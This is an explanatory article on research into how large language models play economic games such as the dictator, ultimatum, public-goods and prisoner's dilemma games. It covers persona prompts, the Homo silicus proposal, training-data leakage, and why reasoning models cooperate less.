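# Persona prompts and language model choices in economic games

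## How do these experiments work, and what counts as following a role or a payoff?

An economic game is a short decision problem with fixed rules and stated payoffs, which economists and psychologists use to measure how people weigh their own gain against other people's. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given these games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often add a persona prompt, which is text placed before the task to tell the model who it is or what it cares about. Some researchers use the model as a stand-in for a human subject, while others study how the models themselves behave. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) calls the stand-in *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Interpreting the results of either kind of study requires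 a little game theory and a clear definition of what counts as following a role or a payoff.

### Putting a game to a language model

In pre-training, developers adjust a language model's parameters over an enormous body of text until it assigns good probabilities to the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In the most common method, human raters score the model's responses, developers fit a separate "reward model" to those scores, and they then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers may also train it on instructions paired with answers that people wrote. Post-training matters for these experiments because it makes the model treat a line such as "You are a libertarian" as an instruction to act on, whereas a pure text predictor might continue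 writing in the same vein.

The experiment is a page of text. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models reproduce and predict human behaviour, prints its prompts in full. They have one line of setup ("You are a player who is playing an economics game"), a paragraph of rules, and a last sentence that asks for a single choice in square brackets, so that a program can extract it. This is a no-persona condition because the model gets the rules of the game but no assigned identity or preferences. To assign a persona, the experimenter adds a sentence or two at the start.

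Models choose their words partly at random, and the experimenter sets how random with a parameter called temperature. A single answer is therefore weak evidence, so researchers repeat each prompt many times (a hundred in Horton and colleagues' dictator games) and report how often the model made each choice. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so in a game with several rounds the experimenter has to include the earlier moves in each new prompt.

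### The four games

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another player, who must accept the split. The dictator earns the most by giving nothing, but most people give something. *Dictator games*, Engel's 2011 meta-study of more than a hundred experiments, found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average and that about 36% gave nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of the $100 and a responder can veto it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer a dollar. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Generous offers are harder to interpret here than in the dictator game, because a purely selfish proposer who fears rejection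 will also offer a large share. A researcher who wants to measure generosity alone therefore uses the dictator game, which has no veto.

The public-goods game involves a group. In Huang and colleagues' version four players each get $20 and decide how much of it to put into a water-cleaning project. Each player then earns

payoff = ($20 − own contribution) + 50% × total contributions.

A player who puts a dollar into the project gets fifty cents back, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing. But the dollar also brings fifty cents to each of the other three players, so the group receives two dollars in total. Each player ends with $40 if everyone contributes everything, and with the original $20 if nobody contributes. If only one player free-rides while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous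 Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, use an all-or-nothing version in which the model either contributes its whole endowment or keeps it. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it among four, so a contributor again gets back fifty cents per dollar. Ledyard's 1995 survey found that people typically contribute 40% to 60% of their endowment in one-shot games and opening rounds, and less in later rounds.

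The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict with two players and two moves. Huang and colleagues call the moves Push and Pull, perhaps partly because the usual labels, "cooperate" and "defect", suggest which move is morally better. Each cell lists the player's own payoff first.

| | Other plays Push | Other plays Pull |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Push** | $400, $400 | $0, $700 |
| **Player plays Pull** | $700, $0 | $300, $300 |

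Pull pays more whatever the other player does. It earns $700 instead of $400 if the other plays Push, and $300 instead of nothing if the other plays Pull. But if both play Pull, they get $300 each, when they could have had $400 each by both playing Push. People cooperate in such dilemmas about 47% of the time on average, according to Sally's 1995 meta-analysis.

### Dominance, equilibrium and repetition

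A dominant action gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. Pull is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, and contributing nothing is dominant in a single round of the public-goods game. These games are convenient tests because a player doesn't need to predict what the others will do, and only one choice is consistent with maximising the player's own payoff.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is an equilibrium for two players to both choose Pull, since either would drop from $300 to nothing by switching alone. It is not an equilibrium for both to choose Push, since either could go from $400 to $700 by switching. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and a game can have more than one. For example, if a responder in the ultimatum game will accept no less than $40,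 the proposer's best offer is $40. The responder can't gain by changing which offers to accept, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Economists usually set it aside because a responder who cared only about money would not refuse $39. A research paper that reports "the equilibrium" of the ultimatum game relies on that extra assumption.

Repetition changes the incentives because players can punish or reward what the other did earlier. For example, the Push/Pull game might continue with the same partner after each round with probability *p*, with both players starting on Push and switching permanently to Pull if the other ever plays Pull. Continuing to play Push then earns $400 a round, while switching to Pull earns $700 once and $300 a round after that. Both options have an expected total of $1,600 when *p* = 3/4, and above that probability a purely selfish player does better by cooperating.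 If the players know which round is last, cooperation fails. Neither can be punished or rewarded after the last round, so both play Pull in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect what happens next, so they play Pull there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Small details of the prompt therefore matter a good deal. Huang and colleagues tell the model that their prisoner's dilemma lasts five rounds and their public-goods game three, so the model makes even its first move in a short repeated game with a known end. Li and Shirado ran their repeated public-goods game for ten rounds but told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Many rounds don't always create the incentives of a repeated game. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the prisoner's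 dilemma, but with a new anonymous partner each time, so no partner could reward or punish them later.

### Preference personas

A preference persona states what the player values in the outcomes. Horton and colleagues use three: "You only care about your own payoff", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" and "You only care about fairness between players". A dictator might choose between Left, which gives the dictator 500 points and the other player 100, and Right, which gives each of them 400. Each persona implies a different way to score these options.

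| Persona | Value of Left | Value of Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 500 | 400 | Left |
| Total payoff | 600 | 800 | Right |
| Fairness (gap between players) | gap of 400 | gap of 0 | Right |

Role-following means choosing the action that fits the assigned persona, even when another action has a higher stated payoff for the player. Payoff-following means choosing the action with the highest stated payoff for the player, and switching when a change in payoffs makes a different action the highest. Under the fairness persona, Right fits the role but gives the dictator 100 fewer points than Left. A model that picks Right may still be calculating over payoffs, with the persona determining how much each payoff is worth to the player. Under the selfish persona, Left fits the role, has the highest stated payoff and is also the best option in that calculation, so choosing it doesn't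 show which process the model used. A selfish choice made under an instruction to be selfish shows little more than that the model can follow an instruction and compare two numbers.

Economists have a standard way of writing such preferences down. Horton and colleagues take their dictator games from Charness and Rabin, whose 2002 formula for the value of an outcome to the person choosing can be rearranged as

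value = own payoff + *w* × (other's payoff − own payoff),

where *w* may differ according to whether the chooser is ahead of the other player or behind. A *w* of zero is pure self-interest, and a *w* of one half ranks outcomes by their total. Someone who dislikes inequality has a positive *w* when ahead and a negative one when behind. In the example Left is worth 500 − 400*w* and Right is worth 400, so the dictator switches to Right once *w* passes one quarter. Human subjects can sit anywhere along this scale. The "only care about" personas mark out its extremes, which makes them easy to check and rather unlike most people.

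A preference persona can also change which game the model is playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, Push is dominant for a player who cares only about the total payoff, because it raises the total from 700 to 800 if the other plays Push and from 600 to 700 if the other plays Pull. If both players care only about fairness, neither move is dominant. Each wants to match the other, and both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Sometimes a persona gives no guidance. In one of Horton and colleagues' sample choices, the dictator can give the other player 400 and keep 600, or give 700 and keep 300. Both options total 1,000, so neither choice could count as a failure to follow a total-payoff persona.

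### Identity personas

An identity persona names a social position, personality or background without stating the player's preferences. Horton and colleagues use political personas, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", in a study of whether price rises seem fair. These prompts don't include a rule for converting points into value, so the model has to supply one from what it has learned about socialists and libertarians.

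Suppose an experimenter puts "You are an environmental activist" in front of Huang and colleagues' water-cleaning game. The role favours paying for clean water, but the stated payoffs favour keeping the money: whatever the others do, contributing the full $20 leaves the player $10 worse off than contributing nothing. On this evidence alone, a model that contributes is role-following, and one that keeps its $20 is payoff-following. The experimenter can then vary the return. Raising it from 50% to 60% should make no difference to a payoff-follower, because each dollar contributed still brings back less than a dollar. Raising it to 150% should reverse the choice, because contributing everything then earns the player the most, whatever the others do. A model that keeps its money at every rate of return, even 150%, is not following the payoffs and is probably repeating a textbook answer about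 free-riding.

The activist's contribution is ambiguous evidence, though. The model may have associated "activist" directly with contributing, or it may have inferred that an activist values other people's benefits and then calculated the payoffs accordingly. Identity personas are also more fragile than explicit preferences because they require much more guesswork. Horton and colleagues suspect that bare descriptions, such as "respond as a 30-year-old male", account for many of the poor simulations in the literature, since the model must work out how being thirty and male should affect bargaining and may fall back on a caricature.

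### Payoffs as text, and two logics of action

Human subjects usually play for money. In the Japanese experiment behind *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, each person received ¥50 for taking part and up to ¥200 more depending on their payoff in the game. A language model normally receives nothing. The $100 it divides is only text in the prompt, and the "other player" may not exist. So payoff-following in a model means that its choices track the stated numbers as a self-interested player's would. Sometimes the wording of the rules also supplies a motive. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, a banker decides how much of an investment to return, and the instructions include the remark that each player's goal is to earn more. That remark is effectively a preference persona, even though it appears in a seemingly neutral description of the game.

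The political scientists March and Olsen (1998) draw a similar contrast between two logics of action in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*. Under the logic of consequences, actors compare the alternatives by their likely effects and choose the one that best gets them what they want. Under the logic of appropriateness, they ask what someone like them does in this situation, and act on the obligations of that identity. In *The logic of appropriateness*, March and Olsen write that people follow rules of appropriateness because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate".

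Role-following loosely resembles the logic of appropriateness, and payoff-following the logic of consequences. The match fails for the selfish persona, whose role is an instruction to calculate. March and Olsen allow for such cases. They observe that scholars who favour appropriateness can treat self-interested calculation as one more rule that belongs to certain identities, while those who favour consequences can treat rules as the results of earlier bargains. They thought most actions involve both logics, which is partly why choices alone may not reveal which one produced them.

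## What is Homo silicus, and what is it meant to show?

*Homo silicus* is a proposal by Horton and colleagues to study people by using a language model much as economists already use *Homo economicus*. A theorist gives that imaginary person some money, preferences and information, puts him in a situation, and works out mathematically what he would do. Other economists then compare the answer with what real people did. Few of them think that people are *Homo economicus*, but they keep using him because his behaviour is easy to derive and often instructive, even when it is wrong. *Homo silicus* would serve the same purpose, but researchers would simulate its behaviour instead of deriving it mathematically.

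### From training data to thought experiments

The argument begins with the training data, which contain information about human behaviour in two forms. The first is ordinary text, in which people haggle, complain about prices, review products and advise each other on salaries. Horton and colleagues' oldest examples come from the Bible. In Proverbs, a buyer criticises the goods and then boasts about his purchase, which captures much of what economists later wrote about "cheap talk" in bargaining. The second form is published social science. Horton and colleagues think developers have trained language models on most or all of it, including theories of fairness and the results of famous experiments.

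Because post-trained models follow instructions, a researcher can use a prompt to give a model preferences, beliefs or facts about its situation. Experimental economists do something similar when they hand a subject a card saying that each widget costs 15 tokens to produce. The researcher can change the prompt and see how the model's behaviour changes.

For example, an economist might wonder why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. A model with perfect competition and free movement between jobs predicts no gap, so she adds one mechanism after another and works out the consequences of each, often painfully. With *Homo silicus* she could also simulate job seekers who are weighing an offer from a startup against one from a large company. If the simulated job seekers keep bringing up layoffs and promotions, she has a mechanism to model and something to measure in real firms.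 (In the authors' own illustration the job seeker accepts a *lower* starting wage at the large firm, which would deepen the puzzle, but a theorist can learn from that too.)

This is why the authors consider the method closer to theory than to data collection, even though it involves experiments, samples and regressions. A simulation shows what follows from a particular model and prompt. A researcher who collects 2,400 answers from GPT-4 has not surveyed 2,400 people, and collecting another 2,400 would only reduce her uncertainty about GPT-4.

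The main advantage of Homo silicus over ordinary theory is flexibility. Charness and Rabin's formula for social preferences cannot take into account that two players are friends, and it gives no prediction for a game with three players. A researcher can add a friendship or a third player to a prompt in one sentence. The disadvantage is that the reasons for a language model's choice are mostly hidden, whereas anyone can see why the formula favours one option. The Homo silicus paper partly addresses this by writing the theory into the prompt as an explicit instruction, as in its preference personas, so that readers can at least check whether the choices fit the theory.

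A theory can be coherent and still be false of people, and Horton and colleagues accept that simulated results "will still require empirical confirmation". A simulation may support a false claim or reject a true one, and without human data a researcher can't tell whether it has. Horton and colleagues therefore mainly recommend using simulations to prepare human studies, by trying out wordings, choosing sample sizes and deciding which hypotheses are worth funding. They add that simulations have a fairly low standard to meet, since trained social scientists are themselves poor at forecasting experimental results. They also warn that if a persona prompt about fairness makes the simulation fit human data better, this doesn't establish that fairness motivated the humans, because nobody yet knows why the prompt helped.

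### What changed after 2023

Horton wrote the 2023 version alone, and its four experiments cost about $50 to run on GPT-3. The February 2026 revision adds two authors, a fifth experiment, dozens of newer models and an open-source package for rerunning everything. In between, Filippas, Horton and Manning (2024) published a two-page conference version, *Large language models as economic agents*. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* has since invited them to revise and resubmit the full paper.

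Language models have changed more than Horton's argument has since 2023, when only the most capable GPT-3 model altered its dictator-game choices when he gave it a persona. The smaller models almost always picked the same option whichever persona he gave them, so the method had only just become possible.

The authors have a stake in its success. Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, whose Claude models appear in several of the experiments, and all three authors disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company behind the software. Horton writes on his website, in *Expected Parrot*, that he founded the company with his spouse and that the startup investor Y Combinator backs it. The code is public, so sceptics can rerun the experiments, but the authors chose which experiments to present.

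### The price of a snow shovel

The paper's most detailed example comes from *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), which reports a telephone survey of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver. In one question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a big snowstorm. Respondents could call this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, and 82% of the 107 people asked chose unfair or very unfair.

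Horton and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4 with six identity personas: socialist, leftist, liberal, moderate, conservative and libertarian. They also varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100). They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations, or 2,400 in total, and scored them from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair).

The persona mattered far more than the price. On average, the libertarian persona's ratings were 2.3 points higher than the socialist persona's, on a scale three points wide. GPT-4 rated larger increases as less fair, but going from $16 to $100 lowered the rating by only about half a point, or about 0.006 points per dollar. Political persona alone accounts for 80% of the variation in the ratings, and price alone for 4%. In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times.

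The model is clearly following its assigned roles, but it is much less clear that real socialists and libertarians differ this much. Kahneman and colleagues didn't report their respondents' politics, so the only human figure for comparison is the 82% who called the increase to $20 unfair. The left-leaning personas always called that increase unfair, and Horton and colleagues speculate that the human sample, which came from two Canadian cities, may have leaned left. But a researcher who can choose the mix of personas can match almost any percentage, so agreement with the human result is weak evidence.

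In the original study, Kahneman and colleagues explained the anger about snow shovels by a rule they called dual entitlement, under which customers are entitled to the usual price and the firm to its usual profit. A shop may raise prices to cover higher costs, but not to exploit a shortage. For example, 79% of respondents found it acceptable for a grocer to charge 30 cents more for lettuce when its wholesale price had risen by 30 cents. Horton and colleagues' regressions include the size of the price rise and the simulated respondent's politics, but not the reason for the rise. Varying the reason could have been a sharper test of whether GPT-4 had picked up the human rule, and the original study provides human answers for comparison.

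The results also depend on the model. In 2023, GPT-3 rated a $40 price for a shovel unfair under every persona, and its conservatives objected to all the price rises, even those its moderates accepted. GPT-4's conservatives were more tolerant than its moderates, and only a few of the conservatives' answers rated even the $100 price unfair.

### Budgets, lotteries and dishwashers

The paper has three experiments besides the dictator games with their three preference personas. One uses a 1988 scenario by Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which respondents divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. All five models favoured whichever division the prompt described as the existing one. This label raised an option's likelihood relative to the others by a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-4, but only 1.4 for GPT-4o.

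Another experiment follows Oprea, who found in 2024 that people misjudge a complicated but certain payoff in much the same way as they misjudge a gamble. This suggests that complexity rather than risk causes the errors. The language models' errors also appeared with both the certain payoff and the gamble or with neither, and the more capable models showed them most clearly when the persona was "very bad at math".

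In the last experiment, 43 models played an employer who had to hire one of two dishwashers. Imposing a $15 minimum wage shifted hiring towards the more experienced candidate, as in Horton's own field experiment, though on average the hired candidate had only one to three months more experience than without it.

### Who is being simulated, and who is in control?

Horton and colleagues devote a section to conceptual objections. Their first answer follows Milton Friedman, who argued that economists should judge a model by its usefulness rather than the realism of its assumptions. They then answer the objections one by one, with mixed success.

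Economists traditionally distrust what people say and look at what they do, yet a language model learns from what people have written. The Homo silicus paper replies that this writing includes purchase records and "stage whispers", in which people explain what they really intend to do in a negotiation, as well as public posturing. It concedes that people who write in public are an unusual group, but argues that this matters little for the questions economists ask, since demand curves slope downwards everywhere. That is a good reply when the question is whether higher prices put buyers off, but it doesn't help much with the snow shovel experiment, where the main finding is a difference between groups of people.

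A related worry is that a model blends everyone into an average. Horton and colleagues respond that models are "more like random number generators than estimators". They argue that a model trained on many random draws between 0 and 1 would return varied numbers, not 0.5 every time. But in their own experiment, GPT-4 gave identical answers in half of the combinations, which shows how little variety can remain once a model has a persona. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey of machine learning in economics, reports the same problem more generally. Human answers often cluster around several peaks, which suggests distinct groups of people, while a model's answers usually have a single peak. Horton and colleagues address this by building a population out of many personas, which they can weight to match human data, so the variety comes partly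 from the researcher.

Economists have also long been wary of computer simulations in which researchers program the agents and then report what they do. The authors answer that they don't write the rules of *Homo silicus*, and that the underlying model limits the results they can get. This is a fair answer for the political personas, because nobody told GPT-4 what socialists think about raising the price of shovels. It is less convincing for the selfish persona, because that prompt practically dictates the choice.

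Another danger is that a researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired result. In 2023 Horton doubted that registering experiments in advance would help, because a simulation costs about a dollar and takes 30 seconds. He and his co-authors instead want researchers to report many variations of each prompt and publish their code.

Changing one part of a prompt may change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. In the dishwasher experiment, the model may have inferred the typical wage from what the candidates asked for, which changed with the minimum wage. When the authors stated a typical wage of $12, the effect of the minimum wage on the hired worker's pay grew from $1.31 to $1.98 an hour. They note that human subjects fill in missing details too, and they treat this as the familiar problem of whether an experiment's results carry over to other settings.

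### Has the model just read the answer?

The most serious objection is that the model may be repeating studies from its training data. Horton's defence against this has changed considerably. In 2023 he compared GPT-3 to students who have crammed for an exam, because it had been trained on the theories but couldn't apply them consistently. He considered this useful because such a model was unlikely to simply behave as the textbook theories predict. He also asked GPT-3 what fraction of Charness and Rabin's subjects chose Left in four of their games. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the correct figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%.

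By 2026 the models were much better at applying what they had learned in training, and the authors now present this as a strength. A student who memorises only that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma is lost when the payoffs change, but one who memorises the definition of a Nash equilibrium can use it in a new game. If *Homo silicus* is like the second student, training on social science should make it a better model of people, at least where the social science is right. The authors also note that models without a persona often choose differently from the human subjects in studies that were almost certainly in their training data, which wouldn't happen if the models were simply repeating the published results.

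To test for shallow memorisation, they ran the snow-shovel experiment in three more forms. They translated the prompt into ten languages, including French and Arabic. They had GPT-4 write ten new scenarios, such as a bakery that raises the price of its bread before a holiday. They also had GPT-4 write ten "adversarial" scenarios, in which the same combinations of politics and price were supposed to produce different answers. Each form gave about 2,400 more ratings. The table compares each persona's average rating with that of the moderate persona.

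| Persona | Original | Ten languages | Ten rewritten | Ten adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | −1.44 | −0.60 | −1.01 | −1.17 |
| Leftist | −1.38 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Liberal | −0.73 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Conservative | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
| Libertarian | +0.86 | +0.85 | +1.22 | +1.21 |
| Variation explained by politics and price | 85% | 46% | 83% | 82% |

The rewriting barely changed the pattern, and even the adversarial scenarios didn't reverse it, so GPT-4 was not just recalling a sentence about snow shovels. Translation weakened the pattern. The liberal persona became slightly more tolerant than the moderate one, and the conservative persona became indistinguishable from the moderate. The authors suggest that these words mean different things outside English, which is plausible because "liberal" often suggests support for free markets in French or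 German.

But the checks can't rule out that GPT-4 is only repeating a stereotype. Its training data includes many texts in which socialists condemn profiteering and libertarians defend it. A model that had learned only this stereotype would still pass the rewriting tests, because a scenario about bread before a holiday evokes the same stereotype as one about shovels after a storm. GPT-4 also wrote the adversarial scenarios, so they may have failed to reverse the pattern partly because it wasn't good enough at devising them. Most importantly, nobody put the new scenarios to human respondents, so the checks show that the pattern is stable but not that it matches how people would respond.

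### What would make a simulation count as evidence

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out what a researcher would need to show before using simulated answers in place of human ones. One condition is "no training leakage", which means the researcher's test material doesn't overlap with the model's training data. Leakage seems to be common. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress and asked it to complete them, and it reproduced 344 word for word. When told to ignore anything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330. They add that a model can benefit from a text without being able to recite it. This undermines Horton's 2023 recall test, because Charness and Rabin's paper could have influenced GPT-3's choices even though GPT-3 got the percentages wrong. Since published experiments have probably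 entered the training data, they argue that the question is whether models can predict behaviour in entirely new designs.

Researchers rarely check whether a model has already seen an experiment in its training data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects, only one of which used new scenarios. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for games, in which researchers search the major public sources of training data before testing a model, to confirm that the game's payoffs and names don't appear there. Of Horton and colleagues' five experiments, the lottery experiment comes closest to this standard. Oprea's riskless version was new in 2024, and Horton and colleagues added payoffs and probabilities that he hadn't used, though they admit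 that early drafts of his paper may have been in the training data.

Besides new material, Ludwig and colleagues require that the model's answers contain no errors that would distort the result. Even small errors can distort it if they differ between the groups a researcher is comparing. Suppose that people on the left rate a price rise 2.0 on average and people on the right rate it 3.0, while the model's left and right personas give 1.5 and 3.5. If the groups are equal in size, the model gets the overall average of 2.5 right but doubles the political gap. The snow-shovel experiment could have this error, and rewording the prompts would not reveal it.

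Their remedy is to collect some human answers too. The researcher puts all the questions to the model and a random sample of them to people, measures the model's error on the questions both answered, and uses that error to correct the rest. When they tried this on classifying congressional bills by topic, human labels for 250 out of 5,000 bills removed nearly all of the bias. The combined estimate was also more precise than one from the 250 labels alone, so simulated subjects can usefully supplement a human sample, though they can't replace it.

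Horton and colleagues accept this and cite the same work. The remaining disagreement is about simulations with no human data, which Horton and colleagues defend as a cheap way to find promising hypotheses. Hullman and colleagues also regard exploration as a legitimate use, but some of the evidence they cite is discouraging even for that. When Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. These are the highest figures across several models and may not come from the same one. A model with both rates would be useless for choosing hypotheses, because it would find an effect about as often whether or not people show it.

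## How do models play when no role is assigned?

To measure the effect of a persona prompt, a researcher needs to know what the model chooses without one. In one-shot games, most ordinary models have been generous, often more generous than people. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have often been less generous, but the difference depends heavily on the model, the game and the wording.

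### Half for the other player

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same game instructions that 88,595 people, mostly students, had received on a platform for classroom experiments. Each model played each role 30 times. As dictator, GPT-4 split the money equally every time. It also offered exactly half as proposer in the ultimatum game, where the other player can veto the split. GPT-3.5 offered more when the other player had a veto, as people do. Neither model ever kept everything as dictator or contributed nothing to the public good, though many people do.

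As the responder, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of people do. In a second cluster of answers, it demanded $50. Accepting $1 maximises the responder's payoff, but it also suits a player who cares about the players' combined payoff, because rejecting an offer destroys the full $100.

Mei and colleagues then estimated which preferences would best explain all the choices. In terms of the *w* in Charness and Rabin's formula, both models came out at 0.5, which means caring about the players' total payoff, and people came out at 0.4. The models' estimate is weaker than it looks because every division of $100 has the same total, so no choice in the dictator game could count against it. Splitting equally every time looks more like a fairness rule. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores how the players divide the total, and they also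 fit a second formula that takes the division into account.

The "Turing test" of the title compares one choice by a model with one by a random person, and the choice that is more common among people wins. GPT-4 passed on average and GPT-3.5 failed. But a model that always makes the most popular choice can never lose, so a model can pass without varying its choices as people do.

### Ten wordings and eight system prompts

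With only one prompt per game, it is hard to tell whether the equal split comes from the model or from the wording. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested this on eight models from eight companies, including Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator's instructions by hand and ran each one ten times, for up to 100 answers per condition.

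They then varied the amount of money, the unit (in some versions litres of water or kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, one at a time, with eight variants of each. A system prompt is an instruction that a chatbot's operator places before anything the user writes. One was empty, three were very short ("You are a helpful assistant"), and four were the longer prompts of the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The models answered in free text, and each model then converted its own answers into numbers.

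Most models typically split the money equally, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. Models that departed from an equal split usually gave away more than half, as Grok, Gemini and Llama often did. Only Qwen 2.5 leaned noticeably towards keeping the money.

DeepSeek and Claude gave away close to half the money under nearly every rewording of the prompt, while Gemini's share varied widely with small changes. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller share.

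The short system prompts made little difference to any model except Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made four models give away markedly more, and Grok's prompt did the same to three of them, while Claude's prompt had almost no effect. The result for Llama is unclear, because the paper lists it both among the models that became more generous and among those that system prompts didn't significantly affect. The companies wrote these prompts for general conversation, not for dividing money. A researcher who tests a model through a commercial chatbot may therefore be measuring the effect of the operator's prompt as well as the model.

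### Does reasoning make models greedier?

Reasoning should move models towards the choice that earns them the most, if only because it lets them work out that contributing to a public good loses money. Li and Shirado tested this in two ways. First, they made GPT-4o, an ordinary model, reason in steps before choosing in their all-or-nothing public-goods game. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps of reasoning, and was 33% with fifteen. In the second test, GPT-4o answered directly and then received another message: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Contributions fell to about 40%.

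Both techniques add more than thinking time. Telling a model to consider the outcomes points it towards the payoffs, and asking for a second answer hints that something was wrong with the first. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's final step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the rules contained no instruction to be self-interested.

In their other test, Li and Shirado compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies, running 100 trials of each game. The table lists the ordinary model's result first.

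| Models | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Every cooperation rate fell, but only OpenAI and Google models had very large drops. Claude still cooperated almost every time, and DeepSeek-V3 had rarely cooperated to begin with.

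Reasoning could lower these figures by reducing the weight on the other player's payoff, or simply by helping the model see which action pays more. The dictator game helps to separate the two, because it contains nothing to work out: every point given is a point lost. All four reasoning models gave significantly less there, so better arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. But they still gave between 28% and 42%, when a payoff-follower would give nothing. Three of the four ended up close to the 28% that people give, and "calculated greed" is an odd name for that. (The phrase comes from a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster in a public-goods game contributed more. Other researchers dispute their interpretation.)

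The remaining three games measure punishment, in which the punisher gives up some of their own payoff and, in a single round, gains nothing in return. In the ultimatum game, the model states the smallest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can spend 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can spend 6 points to take 30 from someone who took points from another player.

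| Models | Smallest acceptable offer (of 100) | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |

Punishment fell with reasoning in OpenAI's and Google's models, but the reasoning versions of both DeepSeek and Claude punished less only in the second-party game and more in the other two. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to simply move models towards higher payoffs, which should have reduced punishment in every game. Payoffs also make it hard to explain why GPT-4o almost always gave up 6 points to punish on someone else's behalf but rarely did so on its own behalf. The wording may explain this difference, since the third-party culprit "took" points while the second-party partner "didn't give" any.

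Li and Shirado also had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both, play ten rounds of the public-goods game. All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing almost every time, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and the overall contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

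To explain the pattern, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to cooperate, while reasoning techniques descend from programs that play poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The point about human feedback is plausible, but the link to poker is unconvincing. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. This could lead a model to treat a game as an exam question and defect, which is the textbook answer to a one-shot dilemma.

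### Later tests of the reasoning effect

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, report a similar gap in a longer public-goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each, and in every round each copy could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Ordinary models contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average, and OpenAI's reasoning models 5 to 13. But these models differ in more than reasoning. In the one comparison that varies only the amount of reasoning, contributions rose with more reasoning. o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run.

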